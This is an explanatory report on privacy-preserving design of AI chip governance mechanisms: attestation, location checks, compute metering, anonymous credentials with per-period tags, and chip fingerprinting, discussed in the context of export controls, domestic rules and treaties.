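# Privacy-preserving design of governance mechanisms on AI chips

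## What governance mechanisms on AI chips are

A governance mechanism on an AI chip is a function, in the chip or in the hardware around it, that reports or restricts the chip's use for a policy purpose. It might help an export official check whether a chip that went to a buyer in Malaysia is still there, or help a regulator find out how much computing went into a new AI model. Much of the literature uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism", and some earlier reports use "on-chip governance". Phones and servers have contained the security parts that such functions need for years. Most of the unease about the idea comes from the less usual step of using those parts to check up on the machine's owner.

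### Chips, clusters and the counting of compute

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. It does many thousands of these steps at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a handful. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games, and the American company NVIDIA dominates their design. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips as of 2023, so a rule about them could leave almost everyone outside AI unaffected.

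No single chip can train a leading model in a useful amount of time, so developers split the work among many chips. Each chip takes a slice of the training data or a part of the model, computes for a fraction of a second, and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can start. The links between the chips have to be extremely fast, or the chips sit idle. A group of chips working together this way is called a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and NVIDIA has announced a government supercomputer, Solstice, with 100,000 of its newer Blackwell chips.

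People in the field call the work chips do "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a chip sustains a round 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would need about 790 years to perform 10²⁵ of them (a one followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand such chips, working together without a pause, would need 29 days.

The figure of 10²⁵ operations comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities". The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why lawmakers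 regulated compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can also restrict who gets chips more easily than who gets ideas, and they can set a legal threshold as a number of operations.

A compute threshold is a rough measure. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Developers can also stay below it by splitting a training run across several places or by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical means of checking the compute figures. All three have relied on developers' own reports.

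Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

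### How a chip can make a claim that others can check

A data centre operator can falsify log files, so a governance mechanism needs a reply that the operator cannot forge, from a part of the chip that the operator cannot rewrite.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its hardware, including how the chip starts up and how fast it runs. The vendor, the company that designs the chip, writes the firmware and sends out updates.

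A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the file, but someone who guesses the file correctly can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

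A digital signature lets a recipient check who vouches for a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A device key is a private key that belongs to one chip and never leaves it. The vendor issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine chip.

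The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the secret keys and checks the firmware. It runs before anything else when the chip powers on. It computes the hash of the firmware and checks the vendor's signature. If the signature is wrong, it halts the start-up; otherwise it stores the hash where later software cannot alter it. A verifier (whoever wants a claim about the chip confirmed) can then send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing that number and the stored hash. The verifier checks the message's signature, looks up the hash in a list of approved firmware, and uses the random number to confirm that the reply is not a recording of an old one.

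A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not whether the contents are true. If the counter behind a reported figure is faulty, or someone has copied the key out of the chip, the verifier can receive a false statement with a valid signature.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) lists everyday uses of such security hardware. It keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones and lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But the makers of commercial versions do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The owner of a smuggled AI chip, unlike a typical phone owner, wants to defeat the protection and has months to try.

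### Four families of mechanism

In attestation, a chip answers a random number with a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. The other mechanisms depend on this, because a location report or a count of operations is worth little unless the verifier knows that a genuine chip with approved firmware produced it. More ambitious versions would also cover the computation the chip performs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could run sophisticated evaluations of a model without direct access to its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a developer guards most closely.

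Location verification narrows down where a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, a "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. In its working paper, CNAS gives the example of confirming that a chip is not in China, which the verifier can do without learning the chip's precise position or anything about its work.

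Usage metering records what a chip does, which might include counting its operations. Related designs would check or limit how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against someone trying to cheat, because NVIDIA made them for debugging and firmware can access them. A meter suitable for a treaty would probably need new hardware, such as a guarantee processor, a small separate processor sealed in with the AI chip to check rules about its use. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades of readiness, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the world's chips had it.

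Licensing and disabling mechanisms go further than reporting because they can restrict a chip's operation. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence to run, valid for a set time or a set amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops, so the issuer can shut it down by withholding the next licence, without accessing the machine. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple version that vendors could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year for existing chips that have certain fairly common security features.

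A licence can carry other conditions. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) quotes Tim Fist, who co-wrote the January 2024 CNAS report, on protocols under which a developer could deploy a model only if it had scored above some threshold in an evaluation, such as a safety evaluation. Much the same mechanisms would also serve to catch smugglers, though that is a very different purpose.

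### From the first proposals to the end of 2026

In July 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published a protocol for proving which data a developer had used to train a model. CNAS later suggested that security features on chips could support it. In October 2023, while tightening its export rules, the US Department of Commerce asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt chips that had them. In January 2024, CNAS published its report and RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Later work often refers to both reports.

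Location checking has since advanced furthest in practice. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software, to become official partners. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use it. NVIDIA said the software currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

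Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The final text was still open on 3 December, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a slate of chip bills for the first time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, has called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but the company has not confirmed his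 account.

### The privacy question

A verifier needs, at least in principle, only one narrow fact about a chip. The privacy question is whether the chip can report that fact while the code, the data and the users' identities stay secret. The operator, who runs the machines, may not want a government or a competitor to know how many there are or how busy they are. The tenant, who rents them, may be running an unreleased model or processing hospital records, and the patients in those records have their own interest in privacy.

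CNAS presents hardware mechanisms as an alternative for governments that would otherwise have to choose between blanket export controls, which catch many harmless buyers, and oversight that invades everybody's privacy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers held back because they could not tell how worn a car was. That market grew once sellers could prove the mileage. An odometer shows the total distance without recording individual journeys, and advocates want chips to work the same way, for example by proving that a training run stayed below a threshold without handing over the model. The user would make a claim and the hardware would provide evidence for it, which CNAS argues in its January report requires no secret monitoring or "back doors".

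The comparison works best when the alternative is inspection, as with a treaty partner who would otherwise demand to see the code. If nobody would otherwise look, even a narrow report reduces privacy. Engineers have also yet to build what advocates describe. IFP concedes that current AI hardware offers no trustworthy, privacy-preserving verification, and its essay is a proposal for a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to produce a mature prototype.

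Critics say these mechanisms give intruders one more privileged function to attack, and that any flaw would be in every chip of the same design. They also see the mechanisms as a surveillance tool. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on the mechanisms, accept that careless ones could help governments watch their citizens and suppress legitimate activity. CNAS warns against repeating the example of the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, a supposed security device with a built-in way for officials to read private data.

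Judging by the proposed designs, I think the critics' best point is about the information the hardware must access to produce its short output.

IFP's design places the guarantee processor on the AI chip's data path, where it has access to everything that passes, and calls for firmware that can be updated after the sale to follow changes in policy. The processor can't verify activity it has no access to, and flaws in the firmware need patches. But a processor with full access and updatable firmware could later report more than it does now, unless the design or the law prevents it.

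NVIDIA tried to calm such fears when it launched its monitoring software. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install the software themselves and can audit it, and that it cannot disable a chip. Jacobs also notes that an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. The requirement of November 2026 removes that choice for some customers.

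## Deciding what the verifier may learn

The designer of a governance mechanism should write down the claim to be verified before choosing a sensor. Checking whether a chip is still in Malaysia, for example, requires far less than a guarantee processor with access to everything on the chip's data path. A usable claim is one that could turn out to be false and that specifies the chips, the border and the period, such as "none of the 2,400 chips in this order left Malaysia between January and March". A designer who starts from a goal as vague as "monitor how the chips are used" has no reason to leave out any measurement.

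The designer then lists the data the mechanism has to read and, separately, the data that reach the verifier. Someone can try to steal anything the mechanism reads, even if the verifier receives only one word.

### From the claim to the data

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. A declaration of ownership covers how many chips a company has and where. A declaration of use would include model weights, training data and code, which a competitor would most like to steal. If a rule only caps how much computing power someone may own, the verifier needs the ownership declaration and a way to look for hidden clusters, but no usage data. An enemy could use a list of data centres to pick targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States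 and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A developer needs much more data to show that it did not do something than to show that it did. If it says it ran a safety test, it can offer evidence from that one job. To show that it did not train an oversized model, it has to account for the rest of its chips' time.

The verifier does not need to account for every chip-hour. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform at most 1,000 trillion operations a second. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared work accounts for 7 million of those, the remaining 200,000 could hold at most 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 7% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier can ignore a gap of that size for one month, but over fourteen months in a row the undeclared operations could exceed the threshold. If the rule were that only declared work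 may run, the verifier would have to ask about every missing hour.

| Claim | Least data needed | What it exposes about code, data and model design | What it exposes about business activity and identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chip is in an allowed country | A signed reply from a genuine chip, and the time it took to reach a server at a known place | Nothing | That the chip is switched on, and roughly where; a permanent serial number also ties it to its buyer |
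| This owner has no more than N chips | A declared count, and a search for hidden sites | Nothing | The size of the owner's business and the location of its sites |
| No cluster exceeds N chips | Which chips can exchange data at high speed | Little, though the layout hints at the size of model the operator has in mind | How large each cluster is, and whose it is if the records name tenants |
| No training run exceeds a set number of operations | A ceiling on each customer's operations; if that is above the limit, how the operations divide among runs | Nothing from the ceiling; the division shows how many runs there were and how big | How busy the customer is, and when a large project starts and ends |
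| Only declared work ran | Fingerprints of all code, data and models, the originals for checking, and an account of all chip time | Potentially everything, unless the checking machine keeps it in and lets out only a result | The full calendar of projects, and the customers' names if declarations include them |

Checking the claim in the last row, that only declared work ran, reveals far more to the verifier than checking the others. A verifier can check the other four claims without seeing any code, so a government that could accept a limit on operations should think hard before asking for proof of the last one.

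Checking that claim can also put privacy at risk before a verifier sees any data. One way to check a declared job is to run parts of it again, which requires somebody to keep the inputs. This would create a store of sensitive prompts where none existed before. Baker and colleagues note that the inputs could include medical records or classified intelligence, and that some AI companies now offer customers a service that stores none of their data. Their suggestions include keeping the inputs for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own and hand them over on request. The storage would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

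### Who distrusts whom

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can do. For governance mechanisms, that list has to include the parties who run the scheme.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways a prover may cheat: lying about declared work, openly declaring forbidden work and hoping nobody notices, running secret work on known chips, and hiding whole clusters. A sensible prover who cheats will choose the method the verifier is least able to detect. Collecting more detailed data about declared work therefore reduces privacy but adds little security if an entire data centre could go unnoticed.

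The prover is often two parties, an operator and a tenant. The tenant may break a rule without the operator's knowledge, and the operator may want to read the tenant's code. A mechanism that lets the operator vouch for the tenant must therefore not give the operator access to that code.

The verifier may try to learn more than it should. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that hardware built to reveal the development of the largest models could also serve to "unreasonably surveil individuals" who use the same hardware legitimately. A sensor can contain a hidden function for spying, and a test can be a disguised attempt at theft. Disguised theft is hard to guard against because the verifier has a good reason to keep its tests secret, since a prover who knows the questions can prepare a model to pass them. Baker and colleagues would limit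 the damage by letting out only a very small result, such as "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room for smuggling out a model's weights. But a single "yes" can still reveal something the prover never agreed to disclose, so both sides also need to agree on what kinds of question are allowed.

The vendor signs the firmware, so it could help a prover cheat or help a verifier learn more than it should. It also has a commercial interest in knowing how busy its customers are. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American officials would have reason to doubt a report from a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether an NVIDIA chip was sending other data along with its report.

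Outsiders may break into a verifier's records, and they do not always need much money to do it. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies from Intel and AMD. An intruder might learn where the world's AI chips are without touching any of them.

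### What cloud providers already hold

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reviews what companies that rent out chips already collect. A provider needs to know the type and number of chips a customer used, and for how many hours, to bill them. It also records the machines' power consumption and the traffic between them to keep them running properly, and it knows which machines can exchange data directly. Some providers also log how busy each chip's cores and memory are, although such detailed measurements can reveal something about the customer's data.

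A verifier can settle some claims from an invoice alone. The same chip performs at most 1,000 trillion operations a second, so a customer who rents 3,000 of them for 30 days can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. The verifier therefore needs no information about the customer's work at that provider for that month. With 10,000 chips, the maximum rises to 2.6 × 10²⁵, and the verifier can't tell from the invoice whether the customer did one large training run, did twenty small ones, or ran a busy chatbot.

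Billing data are a good baseline for judging new mechanisms. A meter on the chip should either provide information that billing records lack or provide the same information while exposing less. The second is quite possible, because a chip can sign a statement about its hours of use without naming the customer. Billing records contain a lot of personal information, though little about code. Heim and colleagues list names, bank details, tax numbers and the network addresses from which customers connect, and providers share some of their records with other companies for fraud checks and marketing.

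Ansari notes that the records also omit companies that own their chips and customers who spread work over several providers. Heim and colleagues suggest partly addressing the second gap by having providers estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who trains for a month with one provider and then continues with another would stand out because of their high rate, even though neither provider sees the whole run.

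Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably verify the amount of computing and its broad type, such as training or deployment. But they considered "detailed workload verification" largely impossible without direct access to the customer's code or data. They use the term for checking which dataset a developer used, how it designed the model or whether it ran a particular safety test.

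The US executive order of October 2023 had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Two developers could rent the same chips for the same six weeks and train models of the same design, one on DNA and the other on news articles. Their invoices would be identical because only the data would differ, and providers have promised not to look at the data unless the customer agrees, keeping the machines working requires it or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues rejected giving providers routine access. They hoped instead that a program could check the data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated, encrypted area of a processor, and let out only the result.

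### What has changed since 2024

Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to pilot confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They also outline how chips could sign a certificate for every job, so that a prover could not leave one out unnoticed. But they doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined attacker.

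In April 2026, Ansari still graded TEE-based checks of AI workloads as "requires R&D" and considered them better suited to small, bounded tasks than to a training run on thousands of chips. He argues partly that confidential computing does not yet work across several AI chips at once, but his source for this is older and also reported NVIDIA's plans to add the feature, so the claim may be out of date. His broader judgement does not depend on it, because securing a chip against a government that physically holds it is a separate problem. The 2024 verdict is now weaker for a single test on a single model, but it still holds for proving everything a large cluster did.

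US law has moved in the opposite direction. The 2023 executive order would also have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but that requirement lost its legal basis when the order was revoked in January 2025. Providers still have the technical data, but their reasons for sharing it are now mostly commercial.

### Domestic rules, export controls and treaties

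A domestic regulator can accept fairly weak technical evidence because it can also demand records, send inspectors and impose fines. It does need to learn identities, since it has to know whom to fine. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep the detailed records and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, much as tax authorities audit selectively. Ansari thinks the counters already in AI chips could serve for now where providers cooperate. Relying on providers is riskier when the provider is also the developer, as at Google, because the company keeping the records then has an interest in what they show.

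A verifier enforcing export controls needs to know less about what a chip is computing and more about who holds it. The chip is abroad, often in a country whose government does not want its companies to report to Washington. As a precedent for such concerns, Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that information about customers in allied countries could go to those customers' own governments, which would pass an agreed part of it to the United States.

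A location check fits this setting well, but Ansari points out that export rules also assume officials can tell who uses a chip and for what, and can stop barred customers from renting computing power over the internet. A location check would not detect a barred company elsewhere using a chip that has never left Malaysia. Officials who notice this will want the system to cover customer names, and perhaps workloads, as well as location. They should have to justify that as a new claim, with its own row in the table.

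Rivals who sign a treaty have the greatest need for evidence of compliance and the least trust in each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume the worst case: developers can train large models across many small sites, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed, intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, and the treaty covers that work too. Any disclosure that proves compliance might then also make a country less safe. They propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Each side's chips would produce commitments, which are short fingerprints of their code and data. The original code and data would go to the neutral site for checking, and only the results would leave it. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today,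 but that they could be after five years of serious effort.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more willing to rely on physical access where technology is missing. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. They could also check that the chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text but not the constant exchange of results that training needs. Inspectors would see the building and the cables but no code. Many governments might find that easier to accept than an unfamiliar processor next to every chip, though this would be less likely at a military site.

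The three reports disagree on how small a site the verifier must look at. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to keep governments out of smaller users' affairs. Scher and Thiergart think a cheater could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips or fewer, so relatively small data centres may need monitoring too. These positions are closer than they seem, because Baker and colleagues count scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster. But to find such an owner, a verifier must still learn something about many small sites, most of which will belong to people who are doing nothing wrong.

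States could also negotiate the delay between an activity and its verification, which Harack and colleagues include among the terms of an agreement. Checking last year's training run reveals less than checking one still in progress.

Scher and Thiergart note that many treaty mechanisms would also work for domestic rules. Engineers will like that, because they would rather not design a separate chip for each purpose. But hardware strong enough to verify a treaty could then end up in ordinary data centres, where it could produce evidence about workloads that export officials haven't requested.

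## Proving which chip is answering

A smuggler who ships chips out of Malaysia could try to have another machine answer the location checks meant for those chips. Attestation should prevent this if the verifier can trace the key that signed a reply back to the factory. NVIDIA already sells chips that support attestation. It built the feature for confidential computing, so that tenants could check a rented chip before sending it their data, but a regulator could use the same signed report.

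### From the factory to the signed report

NVIDIA publishes few details of how attestation works on its chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces the process together from patents, talks and experiments on the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. A later version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), gives the fullest account of attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure is identical for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

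During manufacture, NVIDIA burns the device key into fuses on the chip, where nobody can change it. At start-up, a chain of small security processors checks the firmware. The chip then combines its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of certain parts of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. Different firmware gives a different attestation key, so an old version with a known flaw can't sign with the key of the version that fixed it.

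The verifier then works through four steps:

1. It collects five certificates, which link the attestation key to the device key and the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The chip supplies two and the driver (the software through which the computer controls the chip) supplies three. Since the operator may have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.
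2. It checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
3. It sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the driver and firmware versions and 64 measurement records, all signed with the attestation key.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

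The comparison is useful even though the chip only runs firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still contain a vulnerability, and that anyone with access to the host machine can change the chip's security settings.

A failed comparison doesn't prove tampering. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that these genuine chips may fail attestation under older drivers that don't recognise the repair. An export official should respond to a failure by asking questions, not by disabling the chip automatically.

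A comparison can succeed even if the measurement left something out, which *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes as the most likely failure. The paper cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that stressed the danger of unmeasured settings that affect the software's behaviour. A governance mechanism could have the same weakness. If the firmware reads its list of permitted countries from an unmeasured file, an operator could edit the list without changing any hash.

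### What the report gives away

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a checked report, including an identifier unique to the chip, its model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is switched on. An optional field identifies the chip's connections to the switches that link it to neighbouring chips. Nothing in the list describes the tenant's code or data, or how busy the chip is.

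The unique identifier causes most of the privacy trouble because it lets a verifier link every report from the chip. A verifier who checks a chip daily for a year has 365 entries under one serial number, which could show when the owner sold the chip, moved it or took it out of service. The switch connections may show which chips share a server. Firmware versions are less personal, but an intruder can use them to find machines that still have a known flaw.

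The vendor gets a second record when a verifier asks whether a chip's certificate has been revoked. As NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows, the query has to name the certificate. NVIDIA (2025) states in its terms for the free research version of its attestation services that it will collect the customer's network address and certificates that uniquely identify the chip. It promises to delete them when it no longer needs them, but doesn't say when that will be. The terms also list the chip's identity "key pair", which is presumably loose drafting, since NVIDIA says the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

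NVIDIA also announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need a key tied to an account, and that requests without one would run much more slowly. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*, a single key works for all its attestation services. The company could therefore match an account and a network address to a specific chip at a given time. If one tenant asks about a chip on Monday and another asks about it on Thursday, NVIDIA can infer that the chip has passed from one tenant to the other.

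### Keeping the vendor out of the exchange

The simplest way to shrink the vendor's record is to do more of the checking elsewhere. NVIDIA offers a local verifier that compares the measurements on site, but according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still contacts the company for reference values and revocation status. Using another company's service does not necessarily help. Intel's service checks Intel processors itself but forwards evidence from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA, and it returns no result at all if NVIDIA's service is down.

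NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a more private option, Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA recommends it for sites cut off from the internet and for customers with strict rules on where data may go. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

They also have to accept older information. If a site refreshes its copy every Monday, a chip that NVIDIA revokes on Tuesday could keep passing its checks for six days. A daily download of the complete revocation list would shorten the delay without revealing which chip a verifier is checking. At 32 bytes an entry, a list of 100,000 revoked chips would be only 3.2 megabytes.

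A tenant can run the check for its own benefit, but a regulator or treaty partner can't rely on a check run by the operator it suspects. It has to run the verifying software itself, or at least control the machine the software runs on. Local checking can then keep the vendor from learning about each query, but the verifier still sees every serial number.

### Anonymous chips, counted once

One way to hide the serial number from the verifier is to give the chip short-lived pseudonyms. Each week the chip creates a new key and shows its permanent certificate to an issuer, which signs a certificate for the new key that omits the serial number. The verifier can link reports within a week but not from one week to the next. The issuer, however, knows which chip is behind every pseudonym. If the vendor is the issuer, which would be the obvious arrangement, an official who can demand the vendor's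 records can match each pseudonym to its chip.

With group signatures, chips don't need to contact an issuer every week. Each chip in the group has its own private key, but the verifier checks all their signatures with the same public key and learns only that some member of the group signed. An appointed party, called the opener, holds a special key that can identify the signer. A domestic regulator might entrust that key to a court, but rival governments would have a hard time agreeing on who should hold it.

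Direct anonymous attestation has no opener who could trace a proof to a chip. The chip picks a secret number, and the issuer checks the chip's permanent certificate once, then signs the secret without seeing it. The chip can then prove that it holds a secret signed by the issuer, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement. The chip ties the proof to the verifier's random number and to its own firmware measurements. Every proof looks different, and even the issuer can't tell which chip made it. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most modern PCs, has supported this for years. NVIDIA's documented procedure, by contrast, identifies the chip every time.

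The extra computation matters little for a chip that reports once a day. The larger problem is that a verifier can't count chips it can't tell apart. Suppose the smuggler from Malaysia keeps 2,000 of the 2,400 chips and sends 400 to China. If replies are fully anonymous, 400 of the remaining chips can answer twice, and the verifier still receives 2,400 valid replies.

A one-time tag per period closes this gap. The chip computes

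T = H(period)^s mod p

where s is its secret, H turns the name of the period into a number, and p is a large prime that everyone knows. The chip also proves, again in zero knowledge, that it used the secret the issuer signed.

If p = 23 and H gives 2 for January and 6 for February, a chip with the secret 7 has the tag 13 in January, because 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. In February its tag is 3. A chip with the secret 5 has the tags 9 and 2. The same chip always produces the same tag in January, so a second answer from it can be detected, but nobody without the secrets can match the January tags to the February ones. With a prime this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent on elliptic curves. The smuggler's remaining chips can now produce only 2,000 different tags.

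The group should match the claim, so in this case it should contain only the chips in the order. If it contained all of the vendor's chips, the smuggler could borrow 400 from a friend. The monthly count should have its own tag, separate from those on the location reports, because a monthly tag attached to daily location reports would link 30 of them. The secret must not depend on the firmware (NVIDIA's attestation key does). Otherwise, an operator could install a different approved version halfway through January and count the same chip again.

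Other details can identify a chip even when its signature is anonymous. If only three chips in a country run an old firmware version, a report that includes the version must have come from one of those three. Proving that the firmware is on the approved list, without revealing the version, would avoid this. An anonymous signature also doesn't hide the network address it came from, so the verifier will usually know which data centre is answering. An operator worried about its own secrets may care more about that than about which chip is answering.

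Revoking a stolen chip is harder than counting. If someone has extracted and published the chip's secret, verifiers can compute its tag for the current period and reject it, but they can also compute its tags for every past period, which exposes the chip's whole history. If the thief has the chip but hasn't extracted the secret, the secret is still inside it, so verifiers have nothing to put on a revocation list.

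A practical compromise is to let credentials expire. With a 30-day credential, the chip has to show its permanent certificate to the issuer once a month. The issuer refuses to renew the credential of a chip reported stolen, so a thief can use it for at most 30 days after the report. The issuer does learn once a month that each chip still exists, but this reveals much less than a daily record of where the chip has been.

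### When someone copies a key

All of this assumes that only the chip has its key. Published physical attacks have compromised attestation on current hardware, and Gloria Z considers key extraction fairly easy for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside the scope of the protection.

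Whoever has a chip's key can produce a valid report with any measurements they like, even without the chip. The smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer while the chip works in China. The verifier would see one reply per chip, all with correct signatures. Revocation would not help, because nothing in the replies shows that a key has been copied. If the verifier later learned of the copying, it would also have to doubt the earlier reports, since a signature doesn't show who held the key at the time.

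Counting each chip once still limits the damage from extracted keys. Suppose, for illustration, that extracting a key costs $3,000. If the verifier uses tags to reject duplicates, the smuggler has to extract 2,400 keys to replace the whole order, at a cost of $7.2 million. Under full anonymity without tags, the smuggler could replace the whole order with a single $3,000 key.

The keys NVIDIA uses to certify its chips are even more valuable to an attacker, who could use them to certify thousands of fake chips without opening a real one. Gloria Z therefore considers trust in the vendor's handling of keys at least as important as the rest of the security, and suggests spreading that trust by involving keys from several parties. This seems close to essential for a treaty between rivals.

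A signed report is good evidence against a reseller who hopes nobody will check, but against a state it needs support from something other than a signature. For example, an inspector could check a random sample of the chips in person. If 10% of the 2,400 chips were missing, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

### Recognising a chip without its key

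No two chips are identical, and researchers have tried to use the small manufacturing differences between them as fingerprints. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose fingerprinting because an attacker might extract a chip's keys. The vendor or a regulator would record each chip's fingerprints before sale, and trusted servers would later request them again.

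One test makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The server chooses a number, called a seed, that sets the delays in the race. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so the operator can't simply replay an old one.

Tee and Happel rented 24 of NVIDIA's H200 chips and ran the test ten times per chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight runs per chip and seed as the registered record and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match of two runs, they made no errors, but the confidence interval still includes error rates up to 1.5%. That rate would mean 150 mistakes among 10,000 chips, and the true number could be higher because each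 chip would have far more lookalikes than it had among 24.

The paper also leaves open whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip. Each run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through optical fibre and back. A seed is safe to use only once, so daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registering them would take nearly 12 hours per chip before sale.

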